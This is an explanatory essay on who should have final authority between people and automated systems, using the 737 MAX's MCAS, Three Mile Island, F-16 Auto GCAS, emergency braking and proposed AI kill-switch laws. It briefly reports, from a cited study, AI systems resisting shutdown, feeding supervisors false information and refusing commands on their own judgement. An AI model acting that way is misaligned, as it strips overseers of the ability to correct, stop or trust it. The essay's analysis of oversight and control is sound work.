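People who work on AI safety have also argued about whether MCAS was "aligned". On a common definition, an aligned system tries to do what people want, while a safe system doesn't hurt anyone. By these definitions, MCAS can be seen as an aligned system that killed people. When it received a reading that the angle of attack was too high, it responded as its designers had intended. Those who use this example conclude that aligning AI systems will not be enough to make them safe.

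The objection that MCAS wasn't AI matters little, since engineers could have trained a neural network to do the same job with the same vane. A better objection is that the vane should count as part of the system, and that MCAS and the vane together did not do what anyone wanted. Defenders of the example accept this but point out that an aligned AI could also be part of a larger system that feeds it false information.

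Others say that MCAS wasn't aligned even on its own, because its designers would have wanted it to ignore a false reading. This objection confuses trying to do what people want with succeeding. Some would rather define alignment by its results, such as whether people come to regret deploying the system, and MCAS failed by that standard.

The word "trying" fits MCAS badly, because the system did what its designers had programmed it to do, which is not the same as what they wanted. Treating the false reading as bad luck is also too generous to Boeing, which let a single vane trigger MCAS on an aircraft that carried two. The phrase "what people want" doesn't specify which people. Whether or not MCAS was aligned with Boeing's wishes, the pilots were not in control, because their commands did not prevail.

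Harm can also occur when everyone can still refuse what an AI system suggests. *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits “misalignment”, regardless of the cause?* presents a case in the style of an incident report. After several collisions on an icy road, a route planner diverts 5,000 vehicles in two hours onto a county road that gets little winter maintenance. This causes a 14-mile traffic jam, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow. The planner was steering people away from the collisions, but nobody was monitoring the combined traffic from the diversions. Presumably any driver could have ignored the suggested route.

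### Two recent accounts of losing control

The stranded drivers did lose control in the broader sense used by Chin and colleagues, because they could steer their cars but could not get home, which was their goal. Control in this sense also requires the ability to change goals and enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and any subsystems must pursue goals that fit with the main one.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 could still set a goal but could not reach it, and a subsystem of their aircraft was counteracting their efforts.

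Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough. This greatly weakens the objection that MCAS had no aims. If losing control means no longer being able to reach one's goals, the cause can be a scheming agent, a simple rule or a traffic jam.

They also treat control as relative to a person and to a level, so by their account not every overrule is a loss of control. In the laboratory with the gas alarm, the door sealed at the gas limit the safety officer had chosen, as the officer wanted, so the officer was in control and the technician was not. A pilot whose brake controller pulses the brakes during a skid gives up control at one level, over the brake pressure, but gains it at another, over where the aircraft stops.

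Under the account, a person can seem to be in control even when a machine disobeys them. A pilot who is about to stall wants to stay in the air more than to raise the nose, so a function that prevents the stall serves the pilot's more important goal even when it overrides the pilot. Chin and colleagues partly answer this difficulty by also requiring that people can change their goals. If the pilot learns that the reading is false and wants the function to stop, but it continues, the pilot has lost control of what happens next, even if the function served the earlier goal well.

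Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from the hazard analysis that Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook. That method is based on STAMP, a model of accidents in which safety means keeping a system within limits, called safety constraints, and an accident is a failure of control. Barrett and colleagues use STAMP to draw up a table of ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They consider only a simple arrangement, in which people supervise a process with an AI system inside it, and they call the table preliminary and incomplete.

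The table includes expected causes, such as an AI system resisting shutdown because it needs to keep running to reach its goals, or giving its supervisors false information. But it also includes cases where the system understands the situation better than the person in charge. The system may refuse a command because it has found another way to meet a safety constraint, or because obeying would breach the constraint.

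The discussion of these cases describes the AI as acting in line with the intended objectives and understanding the situation better than the person does. Barrett and colleagues still list its refusal among the causes of lost control. They trace the problem to the supervisor's misunderstanding of the system, because someone gave it permissions without realising that it might refuse a command.

Their framework is not entirely consistent. If control means keeping the system within its safety constraints, a refusal that does so is not a loss of control. But it is one under the definition Barrett and colleagues quote from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They also report a disagreement about whether losing control is itself a harm or only a condition that can lead to harm. Someone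 who takes the second view may see nothing wrong with a correct refusal.

Even when a system correctly refuses a command, the supervisor may not be able to tell that refusal from a mistaken one. MCAS, for example, would have behaved the same way if the false reading it received had been true. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the potential for losing control is lower when people can see what the system is doing and can correct it.

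### Four questions about who has control

These arguments suggest a test that does not depend on what a machine is for or whether it has aims of its own:

1. When the person and the machine conflict, whose input wins?
2. Does the person's correction last?
3. Can the person learn what the machine did and why?
4. Can the person end the machine's action without losing something they need?

MCAS passes the first question because pilots could override it with the trim switches. It fails the second because it activated again afterwards. The cutout switches did keep it off, but they fail the fourth question.

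The third question matters even when a machine yields control completely. In 1994 an Airbus airliner crashed in Siberia after someone in the captain's seat held the control wheel against the autopilot long enough to disconnect part of it. The aircraft gave no audible warning, and the pilots, who were used to Russian aircraft that did, apparently didn't notice that they had regained part of the controls.

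A driver can override ordinary cruise control with either pedal. Braking suspends it until the driver turns it on again, but after speeding up, the car returns to the set speed when they release the accelerator. This is strictly a re-engagement, but most drivers want it after overtaking, and they can end it by braking. The speedometer shows the car's speed, and usually a dashboard light shows that cruise control is on. Drivers who switch it off lose only the convenience, since the brakes, steering and engine all keep working.

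The laboratory door does badly on all four questions, at least for the technician inside. The sensor reading overrides her "open" button, so no correction she makes can last. She can guess that the gas alarm sealed the door, but she can't see the reading or check whether it is true. She has no way to stop the lock, because the power switch is in the corridor.

For a colleague at the power switch, the first two answers are better, because cutting the power overrides the sensor and leaves the door unlocked until someone restores the power. The third is no better, and the fourth depends on whether the gas is real. If it is, cutting the power removes the corridor's only protection.

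## The view that a person must always have the last word

Some people hold that when a machine's action conflicts with its operator's command, the command should always prevail. The machine may still fly, steer, brake or sound a warning by itself. People who hold this view generally welcome automation, as long as the person in charge can take back control.

### Billings, Boeing and Shneiderman

Charles Billings, a physician at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the problems pilots had with highly automated aircraft. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he argued for what he called human-centred automation. A later National Academies report quotes his definition: "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives".

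Billings's principles are stricter than this definition suggests. Pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, so they must be in command. To be in command they must be involved, and to be involved they must know what the automation is doing. The automation must also be predictable, because pilots can't spot a failure without knowing how the automation normally behaves. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilots too, since both can make mistakes. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extended the guidelines to air traffic management.

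MCAS violated these principles even before it moved a stabilizer, because Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that the system existed.

Yet Boeing's stated philosophy for its cockpits is close to Billings's. It holds that the pilot is the final authority for the operation of the airplane, and that automation is there to help pilots, not to replace them. In the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, the flight computers make the control column harder to pull as the aircraft slows towards a stall, and push back on the control wheel if the pilot banks too steeply. A pilot who uses enough force can go past both limits. The software in Airbus's modern airliners, by contrast, normally keeps the aircraft within fixed limits however hard the pilot pulls.

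The 737 MAX fits Boeing's philosophy poorly. A 777 pilot can override the software by pulling harder on the same control, but on the MAX pulling harder did not stop MCAS. Separate switches did stop it, so Boeing could argue that the pilots still had final authority, but the pilots had to know which of several controls would work.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, applies a similar view to AI. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and treats the two as separate scales on which a design can score high or low. A phone camera scores high on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the person chooses what to photograph and when. Shneiderman uses the 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation.

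Shneiderman also accepts exceptions. Airbags and pacemakers have to act faster than a person could decide, so he allows them to work without human control, provided their makers test and monitor them very carefully. He therefore does not defend the view that a person must *always* have the last word.

### What designers and sensors miss

Designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet, and the rules they write also apply in the situations they missed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. If the operator is there to handle the cases nobody planned for, it makes little sense for the designers' rules to override the operator in those cases.

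People who want pilots to have the last word often cite a China Airlines flight from 1985. The Boeing 747 was above the Pacific when it rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The captain pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, roughly twice the aircraft's design limit. Parts of the tail broke off, but the plane landed in San Francisco and all 274 people on board survived. Software that held the aircraft to that limit might have prevented the recovery.

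That is hard to know, because a gentler pull might also have been enough. The flight also shows what can go wrong when a person has control, because the dive began when the captain mishandled the loss of power in one engine.

The argument about foresight shows that someone on the spot should be able to depart from a rule, but not that they will do it well. Boeing's engineers did not foresee how pilots would respond to a false reading that set off several alerts at once, and the crew of Lion Air flight 610 were no better prepared for it.

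Another argument is that the person often has information the sensors lack. The laboratory technician remembers last week's false alarm. On flight 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed because he had reason to doubt his instruments. MCAS could not check its reading this way.

This argument gets weaker as designers give machines more information. When Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare the two vanes, the software gained one of the checks that only the crew could make before. The machine may also have information that the person lacks or doesn't trust. Some pilots have stalled aircraft because they didn't believe a correct warning. Whether the operator is better informed depends on the machine and the situation, so the argument can't support a rule that the operator should *always* prevail.

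### Responsibility and the power to act

Billings started from responsibility. If the pilot answers for the flight, the argument goes, the pilot needs the power to decide what happens on it, because otherwise we would be blaming people for things they could not prevent.

Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In a talk covered by Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the engineer Amy Pritchett pointed out that this responsibility stays with the pilot no matter how much of the flying is automated. This is also true of remote pilots. As automation makes more of the decisions, the pilot's authority can shrink in practice while their legal responsibility stays the same.

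In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator can become a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest person even if that person had little control.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a difficult case of this kind. A self-driving Uber test car struck her as she crossed a road. According to the NTSB, the safety driver had been looking at her phone. But the NTSB also criticised Uber's safety management, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the company's own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which relied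 on one person to watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do.

People often use Elish's idea to argue for giving operators more control, but it is also a warning to those who think a person must always have the last word. Giving an operator the last word formally, without the time or information to use it, makes the operator easier to blame afterwards. An operator with only nominal control may be worse off than a passenger, whom nobody would blame.

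Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what control would have to be like for responsibility to be fair. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they propose two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
2. **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or its operation, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

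MCAS did badly on both tracking and tracing. It did not track the facts, because it lowered the nose when there was no stall to prevent. It did badly on tracing because the Lion Air pilots could not have understood a system they didn't know about, and the engineers who knew about it had misjudged what pilots would do when it failed.

But neither condition requires the operator to have the last word. A function that always detected a real stall, and whose designers understood it and were accountable for it, could meet both while ignoring the pilot's inputs. This is deliberate, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account partly for machines that nobody steers directly, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars.

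The responsibility argument therefore shows only that power and responsibility should go together. This can be achieved either by giving the operator more power or by moving the responsibility to whoever already has the power. The United Kingdom chose the second option in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself and makes a company answer for its driving instead. Someone who thinks that operators should always prevail needs a further reason to prefer giving them more power.

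### What the rules require

Several laws and standards give people the power to override or stop a machine, but they differ in what that power includes.

The US airliner certification rule 14 CFR 25.672 covers automatic systems that an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably. In the version that applied to the MAX, pilots had to be able to counter a failure initially "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". They could do this either by switching the system off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way.

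The rule is weaker than it looks because it covers only the *initial* response, and the Ethiopian crew's worst difficulties came later. A designer can also meet this part of the rule with a switch alone, even if pulling on the column does not stop the system.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, is stricter about what happens after a stop. The emergency stop must be "available and operational at all times" and take priority over the machine's other functions. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets the button by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. This rules out the kind of re-engagement that the crew of flight 610 could not overcome. The standard does not apply to aircraft, and an airliner could hardly have a button that stops everything.

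The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It keeps an older rule that once someone has given a machine a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping. For machines whose behaviour can change through learning, it adds that people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. However, a manufacturer can leave out an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not make the machine stop any sooner.

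Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system the law classes as high-risk be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

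The AI Act thus requires the system to be safe once it has stopped, which a simple right to switch it off does not cover. But Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU laws. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

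### Who may order a stop

These rules mostly give the power to stop a machine to someone near it. In a factory, anyone who can reach the emergency stop may press it, whatever their rank. On an aircraft, the pilot in command decides. Since 2026, by contrast, US politicians have proposed letting a government official order a company to shut down one of the largest AI models.

These proposals concern models that run in data centres, not aircraft, cars or factory machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that to stop a model, a company that controls the servers may only need to cut their power or network connection. Doing this worldwide would be almost impossible. Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a kill switch if they had one, because shutting a system down costs them money and helps their competitors.

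Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the control into the chips. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. Unlike an ordinary stop button, which someone has to press, this system would stop the model unless someone kept approving it. The authorities would have the last word even if they were slow to notice a problem, though a lost connection could stop a model that was working properly.

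The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

Under the sponsors' draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident justified an order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending a single user's access to shutting down the whole system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal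 appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The draft covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It lets the Secretary update these definitions every year.

One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down also counts, even if no harm results. So does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example in the draft is a system that acts against their instructions in a high-stakes setting. A system that refused a dangerous command could therefore trigger an order even if it was right to refuse. That fits the view that people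 must have the last word, since the test is whether the system obeyed, regardless of whether its judgement was better.

California has moved towards a similar power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On 18 September 2026 he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials to study a mandatory "kill switch" and other measures but did not require companies to build one. The order also raised the question of whether an independent organisation should keep checking that the switch works. Without such checks, a company might have only nominal control over its model.

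The officials' recommendations followed in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use this power when companies refused to act. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature would have to pass a bill to give the state this power.

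The case for these powers differs from the case for letting a pilot prevail. A government official is far from the system and probably knows less about it than the company does, but has the advantage of losing less from a shutdown. If Vermeer is right about the incentives, the person who knows the most about the system may be the least willing to shut it down.

An order to stop a model could still affect machines. If a warehouse robot takes its instructions from a large model in a distant data centre, shutting down the model cuts off those instructions, perhaps while the robot is carrying something heavy. The shutdown does not put the robot in a safe state unless its designers have planned for this. The House bill partly addresses the problem by requiring the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to switch to a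 backup system or an earlier version of the model.

### When the person is wrong

The main objection to final human authority is that people make mistakes, and sometimes they turn off a protection that was working correctly. (Automatic intervention also prevents some accidents that people would otherwise cause.)

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators believed there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the flow, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. To carry out a test at Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled several automatic protections, including one that would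 have shut the reactor down as the test began.

Those who want people to have the last word reply that the operators at Three Mile Island were badly informed. A light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Their training had also taught them to worry about too much water in the system. Elish cites the accident as an example of operators being blamed for a failure that had many causes. On this view, the remedy is better instruments and training, as Billings recommended, rather than a machine that overrides its operators.

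That explains well why the operators erred, but it only partly answers the objection. The pumps followed a simple rule that was correct in a case where trained people made a mistake. Better displays would make such mistakes less common, but someone who insists that the operator must always have the last word has to accept the mistakes that remain.

Another reply is that final authority need not be easy to use. A pilot of the Boeing 777 has to pull hard to go past a limit, so is unlikely to do it by accident. This helps with slips and moments of confusion, but does little about an operator who is sure of a mistaken belief, as the operators at Three Mile Island were.

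The view is easier to defend if people have the last word on stopping a machine but not on keeping it running. Factories already work roughly like this. Anyone may press the emergency stop, but pressing "start" has no effect while a safety guard is open. Someone who runs a machine without its guard may lose a hand, which is worse than the drop in production that usually follows a mistaken stop.

But this compromise does not settle what to do about protective functions, because stopping one can let the danger continue. The operators at Three Mile Island were able to slow down the emergency pumps, and made the mistake of doing so.

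## The view that the machine should sometimes overrule the person

People who think a machine should sometimes overrule its operator want it to do so only when the person has missed a danger or is about to cause one, and a warning would probably not help. They usually start from cases such as Three Mile Island, where the operators had time to think and still turned down pumps that were working correctly. Other cases involve a driver who looks up to find stopped traffic ahead and has almost no time to react, or a pilot who has fainted and cannot respond at all.

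Some designs set limits that apply in all circumstances. Others move authority between the person and the machine depending on what the software can infer about the situation.

### What an Airbus pilot can demand

Envelope protection keeps an aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. On Airbus's modern airliners, pilots fly with a sidestick, a small joystick with no mechanical link to the wings or tail. The flight computers normally convert the stick's position into a target load factor, measured in multiples of gravity (g). Centring the stick sets the target at 1 g, as in level flight, and pulling it back raises the target. However hard the pilot pulls, the computers limit the load factor to 2.5 g with the flaps retracted.

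Close to a stall, once the aircraft passes a certain angle of attack, the stick controls that angle instead of the load. Pulling the stick fully back gives the largest angle the software permits, which is just short of a stall, and letting go returns the aircraft to the angle at which the protection began. The engines can also go to full thrust automatically. In a turn, holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67° and no further.

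Such a limit can help the pilot. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without having to judge how close they are to a stall.

The limits can also have drawbacks. When an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain landed it on the Hudson River and everyone survived. The NTSB's accident report found that envelope protection let him pull the stick fully back just above the water without risking a stall, but that the software also damped his commands, so the nose did not rise quite as far as the limit would have allowed.

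The pilot has no button for exceeding the limits. The computers stop enforcing some of them after certain failures, and a crew can force this by switching off some of the units that supply air data. That procedure is meant for faulty sensors, which can make an Airbus lower its nose against the pilot's command, and it is little help to a pilot who needs 3 g within the next second.

Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control among airliners with envelope protection than among the previous generation. The protected aircraft are also newer and better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. They include the Boeing 777, whose limits a pilot can override, so the statistics cannot show that hard limits work better than soft ones.

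### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres behind a stationary truck, the time to collision is two seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so the software can wait roughly another second before it has to brake.

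The car usually warns the driver first and then brakes if the driver does too little. Waiting gives the driver a chance to brake or steer around the obstacle, and gives the software time to check that the obstacle is real.

United Nations Regulation No. 152, which many countries apply to new cars, requires that the driver still be able to interrupt emergency braking. The car brakes if the driver does nothing, but the driver can interrupt it with any action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or switching on the indicator.

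The largest study of such systems so far, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, appeared in January 2025. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government. MITRE matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. According to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*, the data covered 168 models in 16 states, and about 2.1 million of the crashes were of a kind the systems might have prevented. Emergency braking led to 49% fewer crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

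The researchers could not just count crashes per car, because cars with the equipment may cover different distances or have different drivers. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which is described in a U.S. Department of Transportation summary of the partnership's earlier study. It compares crashes the system could have prevented with crashes it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. For example, if cars without the system strike another car 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it strike another car 51 times for every 100 times they are struck, the estimated reduction is 49%. The researchers also used a statistical model to adjust for other differences.

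This method would give the wrong answer if emergency braking changed how often a car is hit from behind, which needless braking might do. MITRE (2025) checked this using the distances that cars had driven. Cars with emergency braking were struck from behind as often as other cars or less often. Needless braking still happens, but apparently too rarely to outweigh whatever makes these cars less likely to be hit.

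Cars that brake automatically generally warn the driver too, so the 49% is not purely the effect of overruling drivers. The study recorded only whether a car had the system when it left the factory, so it counts cars as equipped even if their owners had turned the system off. MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) also reports significant reductions in crashes in which people were hurt, with further improvement in newer cars.

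The systems remain limited. In November 2026 Automotive Fleet reported that the motoring organisation AAA had tested four 2026-model cars at intersections. All four did well in standardised tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

### The last second before the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high g, lost their sense of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. Air Force Magazine reports that such crashes account for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16. The US Air Force tried six warning systems on the aircraft, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and pilots who were awake often found them premature and ignored them or switched them off.

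Since 2014 many F-16s have had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Before take-off the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the software locates the aircraft on the map, finds the highest ground ahead, and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over at that moment. When that path is about to touch the ground, converging arrows appear on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. The software then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot.

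In tests, pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore designed the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the software.

This delay also makes the software's inference more reliable. A pilot who knows where the ground is would normally have pulled up already, so a continued dive is evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines "the last moment" mathematically. An intervention counts as nuisance-free only if, among other things, at least one of the aircraft's controls has to reach its permitted maximum before the closest approach to the ground, because the system acted too early if a gentler manoeuvre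 would have been enough.

The designers at first thought that pilots should always be able to override the recovery with the stick. Flight tests then showed that, in hard pull-ups, a push in the wrong direction lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The designers therefore stopped pilots from working against the recovery without cancelling it. Pilots can't roll or yaw the aircraft during the recovery, but they can pull harder, or cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick. The first pilot the system saved helped it by pulling 7 g.

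Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft from crashing into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organisations built the system and have an interest in its success, but the saves are more convincing than most such claims, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot will very likely crash without intervention.

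Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. If those recoveries were independent, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about one in 560. Unexpected situations were also less likely in a test than on a mission.

### Why acting prevents more accidents than warning

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, put the case for machine-initiated control in terms of probability. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The car's software can sound a warning or apply the brakes, and it may be wrong about both the traffic and the driver. They define three probabilities:

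- *d* is the probability that the software recognises a real danger.
- *n* is the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking.
- *r* is the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning.

If the two kinds of detection fail independently, a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *n* × *r*, and automatic braking does so with probability *d* × *n*. Since *r* is at most 1, braking prevents at least as many accidents as warnings do, and more if drivers sometimes fail to respond. With the invented values *d* = 0.95, *n* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.7, braking would prevent 94% of the accidents and warnings 66%.

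This holds even if the software is mediocre, because both options depend on the same detection. Real cars show a similar gap. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Jessica Cicchino found that warnings alone reduced the rate of striking the car ahead by 27%, while warnings with automatic braking reduced it by 50%.

False alarms are equally likely whether the software warns the driver or brakes, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless braking may cause the car behind to crash into this one. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this but do not calculate how often it would happen. Suppose that in ten of every million moments of following another car, there is danger and the driver is doing nothing, and that the software detects a danger that isn't there in one of every 10,000 safe moments. Braking would then prevent about three more accidents than warnings would,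 but the car would brake needlessly about 100 times. Automatic braking would be worth having only if each needless braking does, on average, less than about one thirty-fifth of the harm of an accident. That seems likely for a brief dab of the brakes but is less clear for a full stop on a motorway.

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the software could raise fewer false alarms by waiting to collect more information. Waiting works badly for warnings, because the driver needs time to react. Automatic braking can wait longer, as the F-16's system does. A machine that is allowed to act can therefore interrupt people less often than one that can only warn them.

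### Stopping a person from doing something

The argument is harder to accept when the machine would block something the person is doing. Inagaki and Sheridan give the example of a driver about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The software can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or briefly ignore the steering (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, again because it doesn't depend on what the driver does.

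The software has to infer more in this case. It can easily measure whether a driver is pressing the brake, but it has to guess whether the driver is about to change lanes, for example from glances in the mirror. If it wrongly judges the lane unsafe, hard protection prevents a safe manoeuvre, while soft protection lets the driver override the software.

Inagaki and two colleagues compared these forms of support in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but not hard protection against changing lanes, even though hard protection prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated software never made mistakes, so false alarms did not cause the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest letting the person take authority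 back, as soft protection does.

MCAS overruled pilots who were trying to raise the nose. Most of the measured benefits come instead from cases where the person has given no command to overrule, because a driver is distracted or a pilot is unconscious. Auto GCAS is a partial exception, because it also overrules disoriented pilots who are steering towards the ground. The evidence that machines should fill in for people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they should oppose them.

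### An arbiter between the pilot and MCAS

Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, argue that Boeing's rewritten MCAS, which compares both vanes and acts only once, gives the pilot too much control. The original MCAS had priority over the pilot, so a false reading was enough to cause a crash. In the new design, they say, the pilot has priority, so a pilot's mistake can be enough. Both designs have a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole system.

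They propose a version called SA-MCAS, for "semi-autonomous", with a software arbiter that checks the evidence before MCAS may act:

1. The software estimates the angle of attack without using the vanes directly. It does this in two ways, one from the geometry of the aircraft's motion and the wind, and one from a model of how the aircraft flies.
2. It keeps the estimates only if the two methods agree closely.
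3. It compares each vane with the estimate and discards any reading that is too far off.
4. If a remaining reading indicates a stall, MCAS acts. If no reading remains, MCAS does nothing.

Curran and colleagues tested all three versions in a flight simulator with a scripted pilot. They increased one error at a time until the aircraft could no longer recover. The table gives the point at which recovery failed, so higher numbers are better.

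| What they increased | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error added to one vane | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot's delay after a false activation | 2.8 s | No failure | No failure |
| Nose-up angle in a stall the pilot causes | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Pilot's delay after such a stall, at 50° nose-up | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

The first two rows support Boeing's revision as much as they support the arbiter. These tests put an error in only one vane, so comparing the vanes was enough to catch it. Boeing's comparison would miss two vanes that are wrong in the same way. Curran and colleagues say their design would catch this too, because it also compares the vanes with an estimate.

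The last two rows are evidence for the new single point of failure. The revised version leaves the pilot almost two seconds less to react, because it pushes the nose down once and then stops. But an airliner 46° nose-up is already in an extreme situation, since a normal take-off is nearer 15°. The loss of protection seems real but small compared with the danger Boeing removed.

SA-MCAS is also hardly an arbiter between the pilot and the machine, because its algorithm ignores the pilot's commands. It checks whether the sensor readings are believable, and if they are, it lets MCAS activate repeatedly, as the original version could. This is why SA-MCAS performs exactly as well as the original in a stall.

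The simulation has weaknesses too. Curran and colleagues reconstructed Boeing's software from public sources, and their scripted pilot corrected the trim with the hand wheel, though real crews also had electric trim switches. They also say that the original design had no switch for cutting MCAS off, but the cutout switches did this. Two real crews did not survive the original design, but these choices probably make it look harder to survive than it was.

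Curran and colleagues recommend that pilots be able to switch SA-MCAS off, but admit that this may seem to contradict their original motivation. If a pilot switches it off when they shouldn't, there is again a single point of failure.

### Intelligent disobedience

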